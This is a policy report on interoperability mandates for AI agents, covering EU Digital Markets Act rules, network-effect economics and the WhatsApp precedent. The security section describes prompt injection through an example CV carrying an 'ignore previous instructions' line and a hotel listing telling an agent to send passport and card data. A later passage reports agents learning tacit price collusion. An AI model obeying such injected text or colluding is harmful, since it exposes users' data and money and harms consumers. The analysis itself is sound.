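# Requiring AI Agents to Interoperate: Competition, Security and Accountability

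## What an interoperability mandate for AI agents would require

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, online services or other agents, with limited supervision. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike chatbots, they can act, for example by sending a message, changing a calendar entry or making a payment. Interoperability is the ability of separately run systems to exchange information and act on it, and an interoperability mandate is a law that requires it. The European Union already imposes one on the largest messaging services, and in July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, told Google how it must open its Android phone system to rival AI assistants. Whether regulators should also require competing companies' agents to interoperate remains an open question.

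Definitions of an agent differ in detail. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), emphasizes delegation, in which the user specifies an outcome, such as a better broadband deal, and the system works out the steps. The OECD explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a longer task. A provider is the company that offers an agent to users, whether or not it built the underlying model. For example, a travel site that licenses a model from an AI laboratory and builds a booking agent on it is the provider of that agent.

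### One booking, three companies

Suppose a user asks the assistant on her phone to find a hotel in Lisbon for a conference in May, at no more than €150 a night. The assistant, which provider A runs, looks up the dates in her calendar and sends a request to provider B's AI travel agent, which returns three rooms. The assistant picks one, pays through provider C and puts the confirmation in the calendar. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (Sharma, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain of travel, calendar and payment agents. In its example of how such a chain can break, an airline builds an excellent booking agent with live seat selection, but people whose assistants belong to a different ecosystem cannot reach it.

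Two kinds of company can stop the Lisbon booking. One is the maker of the phone's operating system, which decides whether A's assistant may respond to a spoken wake word, read the calendar or keep working while the screen is off. An agent's access to the functions of a platform it depends on is called vertical interoperability. Control over this access becomes a competition problem when the phone maker has its own assistant that can use all these functions.

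Horizontal interoperability is exchange between rival providers of the same kind of service, as when a Gmail user writes to an Outlook user. In the booking, it means that B, the other company, accepts requests from A's agent and from the agents of A's rivals. *Vertical interoperability in mobile ecosystems* (Colangelo and Ribera Martínez, 2025) distinguishes the two types by the competition they promote. Vertical interoperability promotes competition within a platform, because users can combine services from different companies on it. Horizontal interoperability promotes competition between platforms, because users who move to a new service keep the network effects, which are the value a service gains from the number of people on it.

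The term "horizontal" describes agents less well than it describes messaging apps. B sells hotel rooms and A sells an assistant, so B is partly a supplier to A's users and only partly A's rival. But A could start selling travel, B could start offering a general assistant, and neither runs on top of the other. Like the messaging rules, a duty on B would make one company's service respond to another's.

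### Interoperability, portability and voluntary standards

Data portability, as the OECD secretariat defined it in 2021, is a user's ability to receive her data from the company that holds it, or have that company send it to a third party, in a structured and commonly used format. The hotel user could leave A for a competitor and take her past bookings, her preference for quiet rooms and whatever else the assistant has stored about her. She would usually do this once. According to the OECD's *Data portability, interoperability and competition*, portability makes switching easier, while interoperability lets different systems communicate. Portability therefore does not make B respond to her new assistant.

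Portability can also be continuous rather than one-time. The EU's rules for large platforms, for example, require continuous, real-time access to a user's data. But such a feed only carries data out, and no other company has to act on a request. The data is also of little use if the new assistant cannot process it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) calls portability without compatible formats or affordable transfer "largely formal".

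A voluntary standard is a published specification that any company may choose to adopt. For agents, the main examples are agent protocols, which are sets of rules for how agents find, authenticate and message tools or each other. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that one agent can delegate a task to another. Such protocols let two systems understand each other, but they do not require B to accept A's business. B's agent may understand A's request and still refuse it because it came from A. *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (2025), a review of EU competition cases, separates technical interoperation from interoperability policy, which is a platform's choice of whom to admit among those technically able to connect.

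The technical part of a mandate appears to need little code and add little delay, at least in a prototype. Sharma and colleagues modified three agent protocols, using about 200 lines of code for each, so that agents built on different ones could find and message each other. In a test with two of the protocols, this added at most three milliseconds, while the language model took 3.3 seconds on average to write its answer. Cooperating research agents are very different from companies in dispute over a payment, but the result is consistent with the working hypothesis in *Equitable Interoperability* (Crawford, Crémer and colleagues, 2023) that governance is harder than engineering.

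A mandate acts on the policy half by taking away B's freedom to refuse. It need not impose a single protocol. Crawford and colleagues cite the American mobile networks of the early 2000s, which interconnected despite running on different proprietary standards. But they insist on a ban on discrimination, because A cannot compete, even if the two systems interoperate, when B answers A's agent slowly or keeps the best rooms for users of its own assistant.

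### What EU law already requires

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, contains a vertical and a horizontal mandate, both of which bind only gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a company that the Commission has designated because it runs an important gateway between businesses and users in one of ten listed categories of service. The law presumes that a company qualifies if it has an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

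Under Article 6(7), the vertical duty, a gatekeeper must give other companies free and effective interoperability with the same hardware and software features that its own services use through its operating system or virtual assistant. The gatekeeper may still take measures to protect the integrity of its system if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and it can justify them. The European Commission relied on this article for Android, where the functions at stake include voice activation and the ability to act inside other apps, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

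Article 7 sets out the horizontal duty, which covers only messaging. A gatekeeper must connect the basic functions of its messaging service with those of any other provider that offers or plans to offer one in the EU, if that provider requests it. The gatekeeper must do this free of charge and preserve the level of security its own users have. The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* lists the stages: texts and files between two people come first, group chats within two years of designation, and calls within four.

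Neither article obliges B to answer A's assistant. B may be far too small to be a gatekeeper, and AI agents are not on the DMA's list of services. According to a 2026 white paper from ICLE, an American law-and-economics research centre, an AI provider can become a gatekeeper only through an existing category, such as search engines, browsers or virtual assistants. Virtual assistants seem the most promising category, because the DMA defines them as software that processes tasks or questions and on that basis gives access to other services, and A's product fits that definition fairly well. But designation would impose the vertical duty on A, which would have to open its assistant's features to other companies, and Article 7 would still not apply.

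Extending Article 7 would require changing the law. The first candidate was social networks, which the DMA's 2026 review had to consider. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* explains that this extension would have required a company such as Meta to let Facebook and Instagram users communicate with their contacts on other networks. Agence Europe's *'DMA' fit for its time, says European Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission saw no clear demand for it.

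A horizontal duty for agents would have to specify, as Article 7 does for messaging, who owes it, who may request access, which functions count as basic, and when a provider may refuse. The basic functions are hard to define because agents don't share a short list of them, as messaging services do. Quoting a price, holding a room, charging a card and cancelling the next day are separate acts, and a duty that covered only the quote would leave the user to finish the booking by hand. A messaging service also only has to deliver a message to a person, whereas the receiving agent has to act on it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open whether and how rules like the DMA's could apply to the systems through which agents identify and rate one another.

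### Why a message can act as a command

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the reply from another company's agent as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

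In the Lisbon booking, B's agent passes on room descriptions that the hotels wrote. One description includes a sentence saying that the guest's passport number and card details must go to a certain address before the hotel can confirm the price. B may be honest and not notice the sentence. A's assistant has access to those details and may send them.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed with a way of writing queries that stops the database from running data as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent, because they have no inherent distinction between data and instructions to enforce. He advises developers to limit the damage instead, using ordinary code that restricts what the system can do whatever the model produces. A rule he passes on is that a model handling text from some party should have only that party's privileges.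 Under this rule, A's assistant could read B's offers but could not pay while doing so. Payment would need a separate step, perhaps the user's confirmation. That seems workable, though every such step removes some of the convenience that makes people want an agent.

The attack surface of a system is the set of points at which an attacker can send it input or draw data from it. As long as B chooses its partners, it can vet them and keep its attack surface small. Under a horizontal mandate, B would have to take requests from every provider entitled to ask, and any of these requests could carry a prompt injection into B's agent. Sharma and colleagues expect common standards to improve security because many parties can audit the same specification, and they warn that translation layers between incompatible protocols create vulnerabilities of their own. They are probably right about flaws in the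 protocols, but auditing a specification does not prevent prompt injection, because the malicious instructions travel inside a correctly formed message.

The mandate's effect therefore depends largely on its exceptions. If no provider can rule out prompt injection, B will always have a genuine security reason to refuse someone, and a mandate with a loose exception would require very little of it. Crawford and colleagues would address this through licensing, with no right to connect for firms that cannot guarantee data security and safety.

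### What the case for a mandate has to establish

The case for a mandate requires four claims to be true: that companies are shutting rivals out or locking users in, that interoperability would fix this, that the market will not produce it on its own, and that the problems it adds for security and accountability are tolerable. Which of them are true may differ between a vertical duty on the phone maker and a horizontal duty on B.

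Much of the writing on the harm is still prediction. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that platforms may block all outside agents to push users towards their own. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* raises concerns about lock-in, where users cannot easily take their data, preferences or the agent's "memory" to another provider. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper from DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, says only that the risk of lock-in "could be significant". Unlike the blocking of an agent, a user's decision to give up on switching leaves no visible trace, so exclusion and lock-in call for different evidence.

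Even a proven harm may have a remedy other than an interoperability mandate. If users are stuck because A holds their history, portability might be enough. If they can easily use two or three assistants at once, which economists call multi-homing, competition may survive without connecting them. Colangelo and Ribera Martínez report work suggesting that a horizontal mandate could weaken the incentive to multi-home. And if A and all its rivals depend on the same underlying model or cloud, a duty on B leaves that dependence unchanged. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* makes this point about contestability, which is how easily newcomers can enter a market and challenge the incumbent.

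Whether the market will deliver interoperability without a mandate depends on which firm is refusing it. Crawford and colleagues argue that a monopolist will not normally adopt a policy that reduces its own profit, so interoperability is least likely to come voluntarily where it would do the most good. This argument is persuasive for a phone maker with its own assistant but weaker for B, which earns money from bookings and has some reason to welcome any agent that brings a paying customer. The CMA wants open standards and shared protocols for agents, and in the same paper rejects "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" of AI.

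A mandate would weaken accountability as well as security. Suppose the user arrives in Lisbon and finds that she has paid for the wrong week. A's assistant may have misread the calendar, B's agent may have changed the dates, or C may have let through a payment above the limit she set. If any company has a record of her delegation, meaning the authority she gave the assistant and its limits, it is A. Attribution, meaning establishing which agent, provider or person caused the outcome, requires logs from all three companies. Without a mandate, A could have declined to work with a company that keeps no logs.

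## What economic theory predicts about competition between agents

The economic case for interoperability starts from network effects. These can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as in a mall, where shops attract shoppers and shoppers attract more shops. Crawford and colleagues argue that where these effects are strong, companies compete for the whole market, so a newcomer has to replace the incumbent as the monopolist. Switching costs, meaning the money and effort it takes to move to another provider, also protect the incumbent. Multi-homing, or using several providers at once, weakens that protection, because a rider with both Uber and Lyft on her phone can take the better price without giving anything up.

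Connecting two networks can remove the larger one's size advantage. Suppose, for example, that a user gains €0.05 for every million people or businesses her agent can reach, and that one network has 80 million of them and its rival has 20 million. If the networks do not connect, membership is worth €4.00 to her on the large one and €1.00 on the small one, so the small one has to make up the €3.00 difference with a lower price or better quality to win her over. If they connect, membership is worth €5.00 on either, and she can choose between them on price and quality alone.

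Now suppose that agents on each network can already reach 90% of the other's parties through ordinary websites. The large network is then worth €4.90 to each of its users and the small one €4.60. A mandate would add ten cents for each user of the large network and forty cents for each user of the small one. These gains might not cover the mandate's costs.

| Share of the other network reachable without a mandate | Value on the large network | Value on the small network | Gain from a mandate (large / small) |
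|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €4.00 | €1.00 | €1.00 / €4.00 |
| 50% | €4.50 | €3.00 | €0.50 / €2.00 |
| 90% | €4.90 | €4.60 | €0.10 / €0.40 |

The benefit of a mandate therefore depends on how much an agent can reach without the other side's agreement. The example also treats all parties as equally valuable, but if the missing tenth includes the user's bank, a mandate is worth more than forty cents to her.

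### Why a large network may refuse to connect

The standard model comes from Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). Crémer, Rey and Tirole's *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet* (1999; journal version 2000) extended it to backbones, the companies whose long-distance cables carry traffic between smaller internet providers. In 1998, American and European authorities had investigated the merger of WorldCom and MCI, which each owned one of the four largest backbones. They feared that the merged company would worsen its connections to everyone else, and made the two sell about half of their internet assets before merging. The three economists had advised GTE, a competing backbone, on the case, and their conclusion favored GTE, but their logic is easy to check.

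Two backbones have existing customers under contract, β₁ and β₂, and compete for new ones, q₁ and q₂. The quality of the larger backbone's service to a new customer is

s₁ = v[(β₁ + q₁) + θ(β₂ + q₂)]

where v is the value of being able to reach others and θ is the quality of the connection between the networks, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. Either backbone can lower θ alone, because a connection is only as good as its worse end. Lowering it costs the larger backbone some customers, since its service now reaches fewer people. But the smaller backbone suffers more, because its customers relied more on the link. This relative advantage grows with the gap in existing customers, and past a certain gap it outweighs the loss.

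Suppose two backbones split the existing customers 80 to 20, and there are as many potential new customers as existing ones. Suppose also that v is 0.25 and serving a new customer costs 0.5, on a scale where the keenest customer would pay 1 for a connection that reached nobody else. With a perfect connection between the backbones, each signs up a third of the potential customers in the model. With no connection, the larger one signs up 40% and the smaller one 10%. Fewer people get online, but the larger backbone's profit from new customers rises by 44%. With these values, and if connecting costs nothing, the larger backbone earns more by refusing to connect once it holds more than two thirds of existing customers.

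Size alone does not make degrading a connection profitable. Crémer and colleagues find that with four equal backbones, none gains by degrading its connection to another, because it would fall behind the two rivals to which it stayed fully connected. An extension to any number of rivals, *Interconnection Incentives of a Large Network Facing Multiple Rivals*, finds that degradation is profitable only if a firm has more than half of existing customers, and not always then. A firm with half the market may still gain by cutting off one smaller rival while staying connected to the rest, which Crémer and colleagues call targeted degradation. A regulator could mistake this for an ordinary dispute between two companies.

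Multi-homing, or subscribing to both networks, offers limited protection against degradation in this model. A second subscription to the large network is useful but expensive, and one to the small network is cheap but adds little, so customers may not buy either. If many customers already use both networks, degradation becomes more attractive to the large one, because it loses less demand. The economist Nicholas Economides argued instead that public protocols, easy entry and customers with several connections made it very unlikely that any backbone in this market would profit from degrading its links.

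The two views differ mostly about how much of the network remains reachable after a refusal. If the open web kept θ from falling below 0.9, a mandate would be less valuable. The larger backbone in the example would also lose most of its motive for refusing, because it would gain less than 1% by doing so.

The literature leans towards policies that promote compatibility, but not unanimously. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this research, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms "probably seek incompatibility too often" and favour thoughtful policies that promote compatibility. Vanberg (2005), in *Network Externalities and Interconnection Incentives*, expects the market to find its own ways to balance compatibility against variety, and concludes that government requirements will not do better.

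### Which case agents resemble

People join the messaging service their friends use, but someone who books a Lisbon hotel through A's assistant gains almost nothing directly when other people adopt it. She gains from the hotels, airlines and banks it can deal with, and most of them have websites open to anybody. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* (2026) similarly argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which assistants run, appear to have weaker network effects than traditional platforms because one user gains little when another joins. For now, the 90% row of the table seems a better first guess for agents than the 0% row.

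That could change if businesses start to serve agents through special connections instead of websites. CERRE's *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* (2025), by the competition lawyer Friso Bostoen and the information-systems professor Jan Krämer, warns of an indirect network effect. If developers must adapt their apps to each agent, they may do it for only a few, and users will drift towards those few. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT can already run apps from Booking.com and Expedia inside a conversation, according to ICLE, and can buy from Etsy, Walmart and shops on Shopify. But Etsy, Walmart and Shopify are also working with Google on an open standard for purchases by agents. As long as businesses multi-home, a popular assistant does not take sellers away from the others.

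Agents may also have a network effect that works through learning. Developers improve them with feedback on which results people liked, so more users mean more feedback and a better product. CERRE considers this effect very relevant for agents that act as personal assistants, but notes that extra data probably brings diminishing returns once a dataset is large. ICLE replies that data is becoming abundant and that large platforms have so far failed to turn their data into a decisive lead over start-ups. However, its evidence is mostly about building models, and a general ability such as writing well is different from knowing a user's preferences, such as which hotels they would dislike. Even if the effect is real, it may give little support to an interoperability mandate, because a duty to answer requests does not oblige anyone to share what they have learned from users.

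### Foreclosure of agents and foreclosure by agents

Foreclosure means shutting a rival out of a market by controlling something it needs. Bostoen and Krämer consider the foreclosure of agents a nearer risk than foreclosure by agents.

An agent can lose access to its inputs or to its users. Its inputs include the phone functions and outside services that the Lisbon booking relied on. According to CERRE, providers that license someone else's model also face the risk that its owner will open access early to attract them and restrict it once they depend on it. A phone maker can limit a rival agent's access to users by preinstalling its own assistant and making it the default. In *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability*, Bostoen and Krämer (2024) expected that letting users choose their agent would be far more complex than letting them choose a browser engine, because an agent reaches deeper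 into the device.

It remains uncertain how much pre-installation helps an assistant compete. Meta built its assistant into WhatsApp, yet ICLE reports that Meta AI had less than 1% of chatbot traffic in January 2026. This counts against the theory, unless the figure covers only visits to chatbot websites and so misses people who use the assistant inside WhatsApp. Over the same period, Gemini, which Google distributes through Android, was taking share from ChatGPT. Neither fact separates the effect of pre-installation from that of product quality.

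In the reverse case, the agent would foreclose other services. Once people rely on A's assistant to choose for them, A can steer bookings to its own travel service or to whoever pays it. The European Commission found in 2017 that Google had done something similar, illegally favouring its own shopping service in its search results. People can at least see which search result comes first, whereas an agent may make the whole selection out of sight. CERRE considers the danger greatest where users pay nothing and the provider earns its money from sellers. According to ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* (2026), agents could become gateways of this kind even without owning any of the services they recommend.

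A vertical mandate is well suited to the first of these dangers because it requires the phone maker to share the functions that its own assistant uses. A horizontal mandate is poorly suited to the danger of steering. Requiring B to respond to A's assistant doesn't help B if that assistant never sends it a request. B would need a rule requiring A to consider outside services on equal terms, which is closer to the ban on discrimination that Crawford and colleagues attach to interoperability. They admit that such a ban may be hard to enforce when the discrimination is built into an algorithm, and suggest paying whistleblowers.

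The prospect of steering also gives smaller companies a reason to refuse. If users just ask an assistant for a pizza, the delivery app that brings it becomes interchangeable with any other. The press calls this the "DoorDash problem", a label also used in CERRE's paper. B might therefore turn away A's assistant, even though it brings paying customers, because B would rather have customers who remember its name. A company with no market power could refuse for this reason, and the backbone model doesn't cover that case.

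### Memory as a switching cost

An agent that has worked for someone for years has a record of her preference for quiet rooms, the airline that lost her luggage and how much she will pay to avoid a connection. CERRE expects users to be reluctant to leave if they cannot take this memory with them. In the euro example, suppose the memory is worth €1.00 to her. With a full mandate, both networks offer €5.00 of reach, but she stays with her present provider unless a rival is at least €1.00 better or cheaper. In the 90% case, the memory gives her a stronger reason to stay than the difference in reach, which is only €0.30.

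Portability would help, but part of what an agent has learned may not exist as a transferable list of preferences. Bostoen and Krämer note that portability is much more complex for personalised AI than for ordinary data. A file of past bookings is easy to hand over, but it records only the user's choices, not what the agent inferred from them.

Farrell and Klemperer write that switching costs can encourage small-scale entry while discouraging sellers from competing for one another's existing customers. If this applies to agents, new assistants would attract first-time users fairly easily but struggle to win over people who have used another assistant for years. The market could therefore look competitive while it is growing and become much less so once most people have an assistant.

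### Whether agents make a mandate unnecessary

Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents will bring about interoperability largely by themselves. Given descriptions of two services' programming interfaces, an agent can match their fields and write code to translate between them, a job that used to take engineers weeks. Where a service offers no such interface, the agent can click and type on the website as a person would. If B refuses to connect to A's assistant, the assistant can use the booking page that B built for humans. Marro and Torr call the result universal interoperability, meaning that any two digital services can exchange data and use each other's functions through AI.

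Marro and Torr have strong evidence on agents' ability. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on websites, the best success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans. In the euro example, they are in effect claiming that the reachable share will approach 100% without any law.

The weak point in this argument is that platforms can refuse to admit agents. They can detect and block automated visitors, forbid them in their terms of service, or sue, as Amazon did when Perplexity's agent shopped on its site. Marro and Torr describe defences such as AI Labyrinth, a tool from the internet company Cloudflare that leads suspected AI crawlers through pages of nonsense. A better agent may get past a given defence, but a provider with a reputation and assets to lose can't build a business on evading the companies its users deal with.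 Marro and Torr also accept that agents should respect the same billing, rate limits and contracts as human developers. This is reasonable, but it undermines much of the claim that interoperability is unavoidable, since B's contract can prohibit agents.

The argument also applies only to what a person can do through a screen. Translation helps A's assistant use B's website but does little for it on a phone. For example, the operating system controls whether an assistant can listen for a spoken command while the screen is off, and the assistant can't change that by clicking. Easy translation therefore weakens the case for a horizontal mandate more than the case for a vertical one.

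Marro and Torr respond to calls to regulate first by arguing that legislation is slow and that agents can offer portability in the meantime. They also want legal rules, and they concede that lock-in may move from platforms to agents, which would give a large agent provider the bargaining power that platforms have today. To address this, they propose open-source agents and logs that show which services an agent considered. If they are right about the technology, rules are needed more for how A chooses among services and less for whether B answers.

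### Objections to a mandate and how far they hold

A mandate may lock in a standard before it has matured. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator that can block changes to an interface can slow innovation, and that a common interface can rule out products that don't fit it. They propose that changes take effect automatically after a set number of days unless the regulator rejects them, and they note that a mandate on a few dominant platforms leaves everyone else free to ignore the interface. These responses work better for an operating system, whose functions are fairly settled, than for agents, whose main protocols date from 2024 and 2025. The engineers who write those protocols probably don't yet know which messages agents will most need to exchange.

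Interoperability might also reduce multi-homing. In the first version of the euro example, a user of the small network gains €4.00 by also joining the large one. After a mandate, she gains nothing from a second membership and may drop it. She loses nothing if she was multi-homing only to reach more people, but someone who uses two assistants also learns which is better, and companies compete harder for a user who can move her next request elsewhere. Crawford and colleagues expect interoperability to make multi-homing easier in some markets, such as those where sellers can list their goods on several marketplaces through one interface. It is hard to guess which effect would dominate for agents.

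The worry that a mandate would entrench incumbents has precedent. Large companies send the most engineers to standards bodies, and Crawford and colleagues cite evidence that members of a mobile-phone consortium worked their own patents into its standards. They propose giving a regulator the final say and adding consumer groups and independent experts to the technical committee. They also suggest requiring companies that seek access to offer it in return. This could backfire for agents, because a small travel agency that wanted requests from a large company's assistant would have to open its own service to that company.

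Collusion is a less familiar concern. *Agentic AI* (2026), by Prompers, Ford and colleagues at the law firm Linklaters, describes a 2025 experiment in which AI agents played a repeated pricing game. Without communicating, the agents learned to charge high prices, punish any rival that cut its price, and then raise prices again. The paper also warns that competitors could hide instructions to each other's agents in published text. The agents in the experiment colluded with no connection between them and needed only to see each other's prices, so the result is weaker evidence against a mandate than it first appears. A mandate could still make collusion easier. If A also sells travel and B must answer every request from A's agent, A has a continuous feed of a competitor's prices in a standard format. Competition law forbids companies from agreeing on prices, whether people or software make the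 agreement, but parallel pricing without an agreement is not in itself illegal.

The broadest objection is about timing. ICLE argues that technology, business models and market structure are all unsettled, so lawmakers would have to predict both the direction and the speed of change. They might overestimate how long today's leaders will last and discourage experiments that would have displaced those leaders. ICLE grants that new gatekeepers may become entrenched while lawmakers wait, and it advises acting "early, but not too early".

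Crawford and colleagues, who wrote before the current agents came to market, give reasons to worry more about intervening too late. Where network effects are strong, a rival good enough to unseat the incumbent may never arrive. They write that Google's market power grew during the decade the European Commission spent on remedies for Google Search. Bostoen and Krämer add that technological upheavals give new companies a rare chance to grow large enough to challenge gatekeepers.

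When to intervene depends largely on which mistake is easier to undo. Lawmakers can repeal a mandate that proves useless, though companies will have spent money on it and exposed themselves to new attacks. A market that has tipped to one provider may stay that way for many years, which favours early action where tipping is likely. This argument applies readily to the phone maker, whose operating system has long been dominant, so nobody can call a vertical duty premature on the ground that the market is new. ICLE's caution carries more weight for a horizontal duty between agents, because new firms are still entering and the network effects look moderate.

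### What only data on switching could settle

These models don't show how large the effects are for agents. Which outcome the backbone model predicts depends on v and on the gap in existing customers, and nobody has published estimates of either for AI assistants that would settle the question. The most useful evidence would be the share of people who use two or more assistants, how they divide their requests, how many switch their main assistant in a year, and whether those who can import their history switch more often. Such figures for 2025 and 2026 do not seem to be public.

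The available data are on market share. ChatGPT accounted for about 86% of global chatbot traffic between April 2024 and March 2025, and for about 65% in January 2026, according to ICLE, which takes the fall as a sign of how quickly leadership can change. The fall does suggest that ChatGPT's lead was less secure than a strong network effect would have made it. But it could have happened without any users switching. If ChatGPT's traffic had stayed at 86 units while its rivals' grew from 14 to 46, its share would still have dropped to 65%. The rivals' growth could have come from first-time users, or from ChatGPT users who opened a second account.

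These explanations have different implications for policy. If users switched assistants, lock-in is weak and there is little for a mandate to fix. If they added a second assistant, multi-homing already provides some of the benefits of a mandate. If the growth came from newcomers, the figures fit Farrell and Klemperer's account of entry under switching costs, but are weak evidence on whether established users can leave. Chatbot traffic is also an imperfect guide to agents. A person who asks a chatbot occasional questions loses little by trying another, while someone whose agent has handled her travel, bills and calendar for three years has much more to lose. In 2026, few people had used an agent for that long.

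## How earlier mandates turned out: messaging and bank accounts

The EU has forced companies to open up two services that partly resemble AI agents. Since 2018, banks have had to let licensed outside firms read customers' accounts and start payments from them. Since 2024, WhatsApp has had to connect to rival messaging services that ask. The messaging rule is the closest legal precedent for a horizontal mandate on agents, but the banking rule covers activity more like what agents do, because the outside firms act for customers and can spend their money.

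### What Article 7 requires, step by step

So far, only Meta has to grant interoperability requests under Article 7, the DMA's messaging rule. The Commission designated it as a gatekeeper for WhatsApp and Messenger in September 2023 but did not designate Google for Gmail or Microsoft for Outlook.com. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) explains that these email services use open standards and are not an important gateway between businesses and users. A provider whose agents already used an open protocol could try the same argument.

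Meta must publish a reference offer with the technical specifications and general terms, so that a start-up can see what connecting involves before it applies. The applicant can request some or all of the basic functions, which become mandatory in stages. Meta then has three months to fulfil any reasonable request, according to the European Commission.

| Function | Deadline for WhatsApp | First launch with an outside app |
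|---|---|---|
| Messages and files between two people | March 2024 | November 2025 |
| Group chats | September 2025 | December 2026 |
| Voice and video calls | September 2027 | None yet |

The gaps of 20 and 15 months don't show that Meta broke the law, because the deadlines require Meta to be ready, while a launch also requires a partner to be ready. Meta (2024) warned in an engineering post that public release could take longer than the three months.

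The duty to preserve users' security extends to end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. In *One Protocol to Rule Them All*, Blessing and Anderson (2023) pointed out that this settles little. Threema, a Swiss messaging app, had until recently lacked forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone later steals a key. Blessing and Anderson asked whether that would entitle a gatekeeper to refuse to interoperate, and whether the gatekeeper could demand another company's source code to check its security. Article 7 has an integrity exception like the one for operating systems, but does not list acceptable reasons for refusing.

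### What Meta built

Blessing and Anderson expected that either all services would adopt a common protocol, or each would publish an interface and let others build a bridge to it on the user's phone. Meta's main design instead has the other company's app connect directly to WhatsApp's servers using WhatsApp's protocol.

When someone connects to WhatsApp from an outside app, that app's company signs a digital token confirming that she owns her username or email address. WhatsApp checks the signature and gives her an internal identifier. Her app then encrypts each message with the Signal Protocol, which WhatsApp already uses, or with another protocol that the outside company can show is equally secure. Photos and videos stay on the outside company's servers until the recipient's phone downloads them through a Meta proxy.

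Meta argues that this design lowers costs for newcomers and lets Meta run many of its usual checks for spam and scams. Threema complains that a partner must in effect build a light version of Meta's app into its own. The XMPP Standards Foundation maintains XMPP, an open messaging protocol on which WhatsApp was first built. Its *Open Letter to Meta* asks for federation, in which each provider keeps its own servers and policies and the servers exchange messages, as in email.

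Federation would give rivals more independence, but Meta would lose its direct view of the sender's device. Meta has discussed a compromise in which a partner puts its own server between its users and Meta. Meta says it would then impose extra requirements, because it could no longer see connection details that help it spot spammers. The security concern is fair, but keeping that direct view means rivals' users have to connect to Meta's infrastructure. An agent mandate that let the largest provider write the interface would probably lead to the same dispute.

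### Who joined, and how many people use it

The first two partners were start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket. BirdyChat, since renamed Balsio, is a work messenger that identifies people by email address. Haiket specialises in voice messages with live transcription. BirdyChat opened to the public in May 2026, after about 50,000 people had joined its waiting list, according to Brussels Signal (2026). A month later, the journalist David Lee could only join a waiting list for Haiket, as he wrote in *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing* (2026).

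Neither Meta nor the Commission seems to have published how many people use the connection. The waiting list is a poor substitute, since some people on it may never have messaged a WhatsApp user. Even if all of them had, they would be about a thousandth of the 45 million monthly EU users a service needs before the DMA presumes it is a gatekeeper.

WhatsApp opened group chats to other apps in Europe on 4 December 2026, with Balsio as the only partner. Stan (2026), in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*, notes that Meta has named only two partner apps since the rules took effect and that neither is a major rival. Meta expects its other partners to add groups soon. A mixed group also has fewer features than an ordinary WhatsApp chat. GeekRadar's *WhatsApp opens group chats to Balsio in Europe. Here’s what members share* (2026) reports that mixed groups are limited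 to 20 people and don't support calls, editing or deleting. Balsio users can receive voice notes from WhatsApp but can't send them.

The biggest obstacle may be that WhatsApp leaves third-party chats off by default. A Balsio user can reach only those contacts who have switched the feature on in their settings and selected Balsio. Until a contact does so, the app shows the message "Waiting for contact to enable chats", according to BirdyChat. Lee complains that he still can't delete WhatsApp because he would first have to talk everyone he knows through the settings.

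In the earlier euro example, a full connection raised the value of the small network from €1.00 to €5.00. If only 5% of the larger network's users switch the connection on, the value rises to just €1.20. In that case, the connection works, but it adds very little of the competition the law was meant to bring.

Meta's default is nevertheless the one Blessing and Anderson recommended for privacy. They argued that someone who signs up to one service has agreed to be found only there, and that many people deliberately use different apps for work and family. A regulator could require a clear prompt asking every user to choose, which would respect those concerns without hiding the option in a menu.

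### Why Signal and Threema stayed out

Smaller services can ignore Article 7, and the best-known privacy-focused apps, Signal and Threema, have done so. Mimikama reports that both fear a connection would weaken their standards.

Threema has given its reasons in detail. It identifies people by anonymous IDs, while WhatsApp uses phone numbers, and it says it could not verify what WhatsApp does with the data it receives. Threema also has a commercial reason, because it depends on app sales and a WhatsApp user who could message Threema contacts from WhatsApp would have less reason to buy the app.

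Threema is raising the earlier concern about multi-homing. Its customers might well gain from a connection to WhatsApp, but some of its revenue comes from people who already have WhatsApp and buy Threema as a second app, and a connection would give them a reason not to. A company that wants people to install its specialist travel agent's app could likewise conclude that accepting requests from a general assistant would give them a reason not to.

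The Commission is more hopeful. Its staff document treats the two launches as confirmation of demand and mentions that various established services have expressed interest, though none of them had connected by April 2026. The launches show that start-ups want access to WhatsApp's users, but provide much less evidence about whether those users want to hear from them.

### Why the Commission left social networks alone

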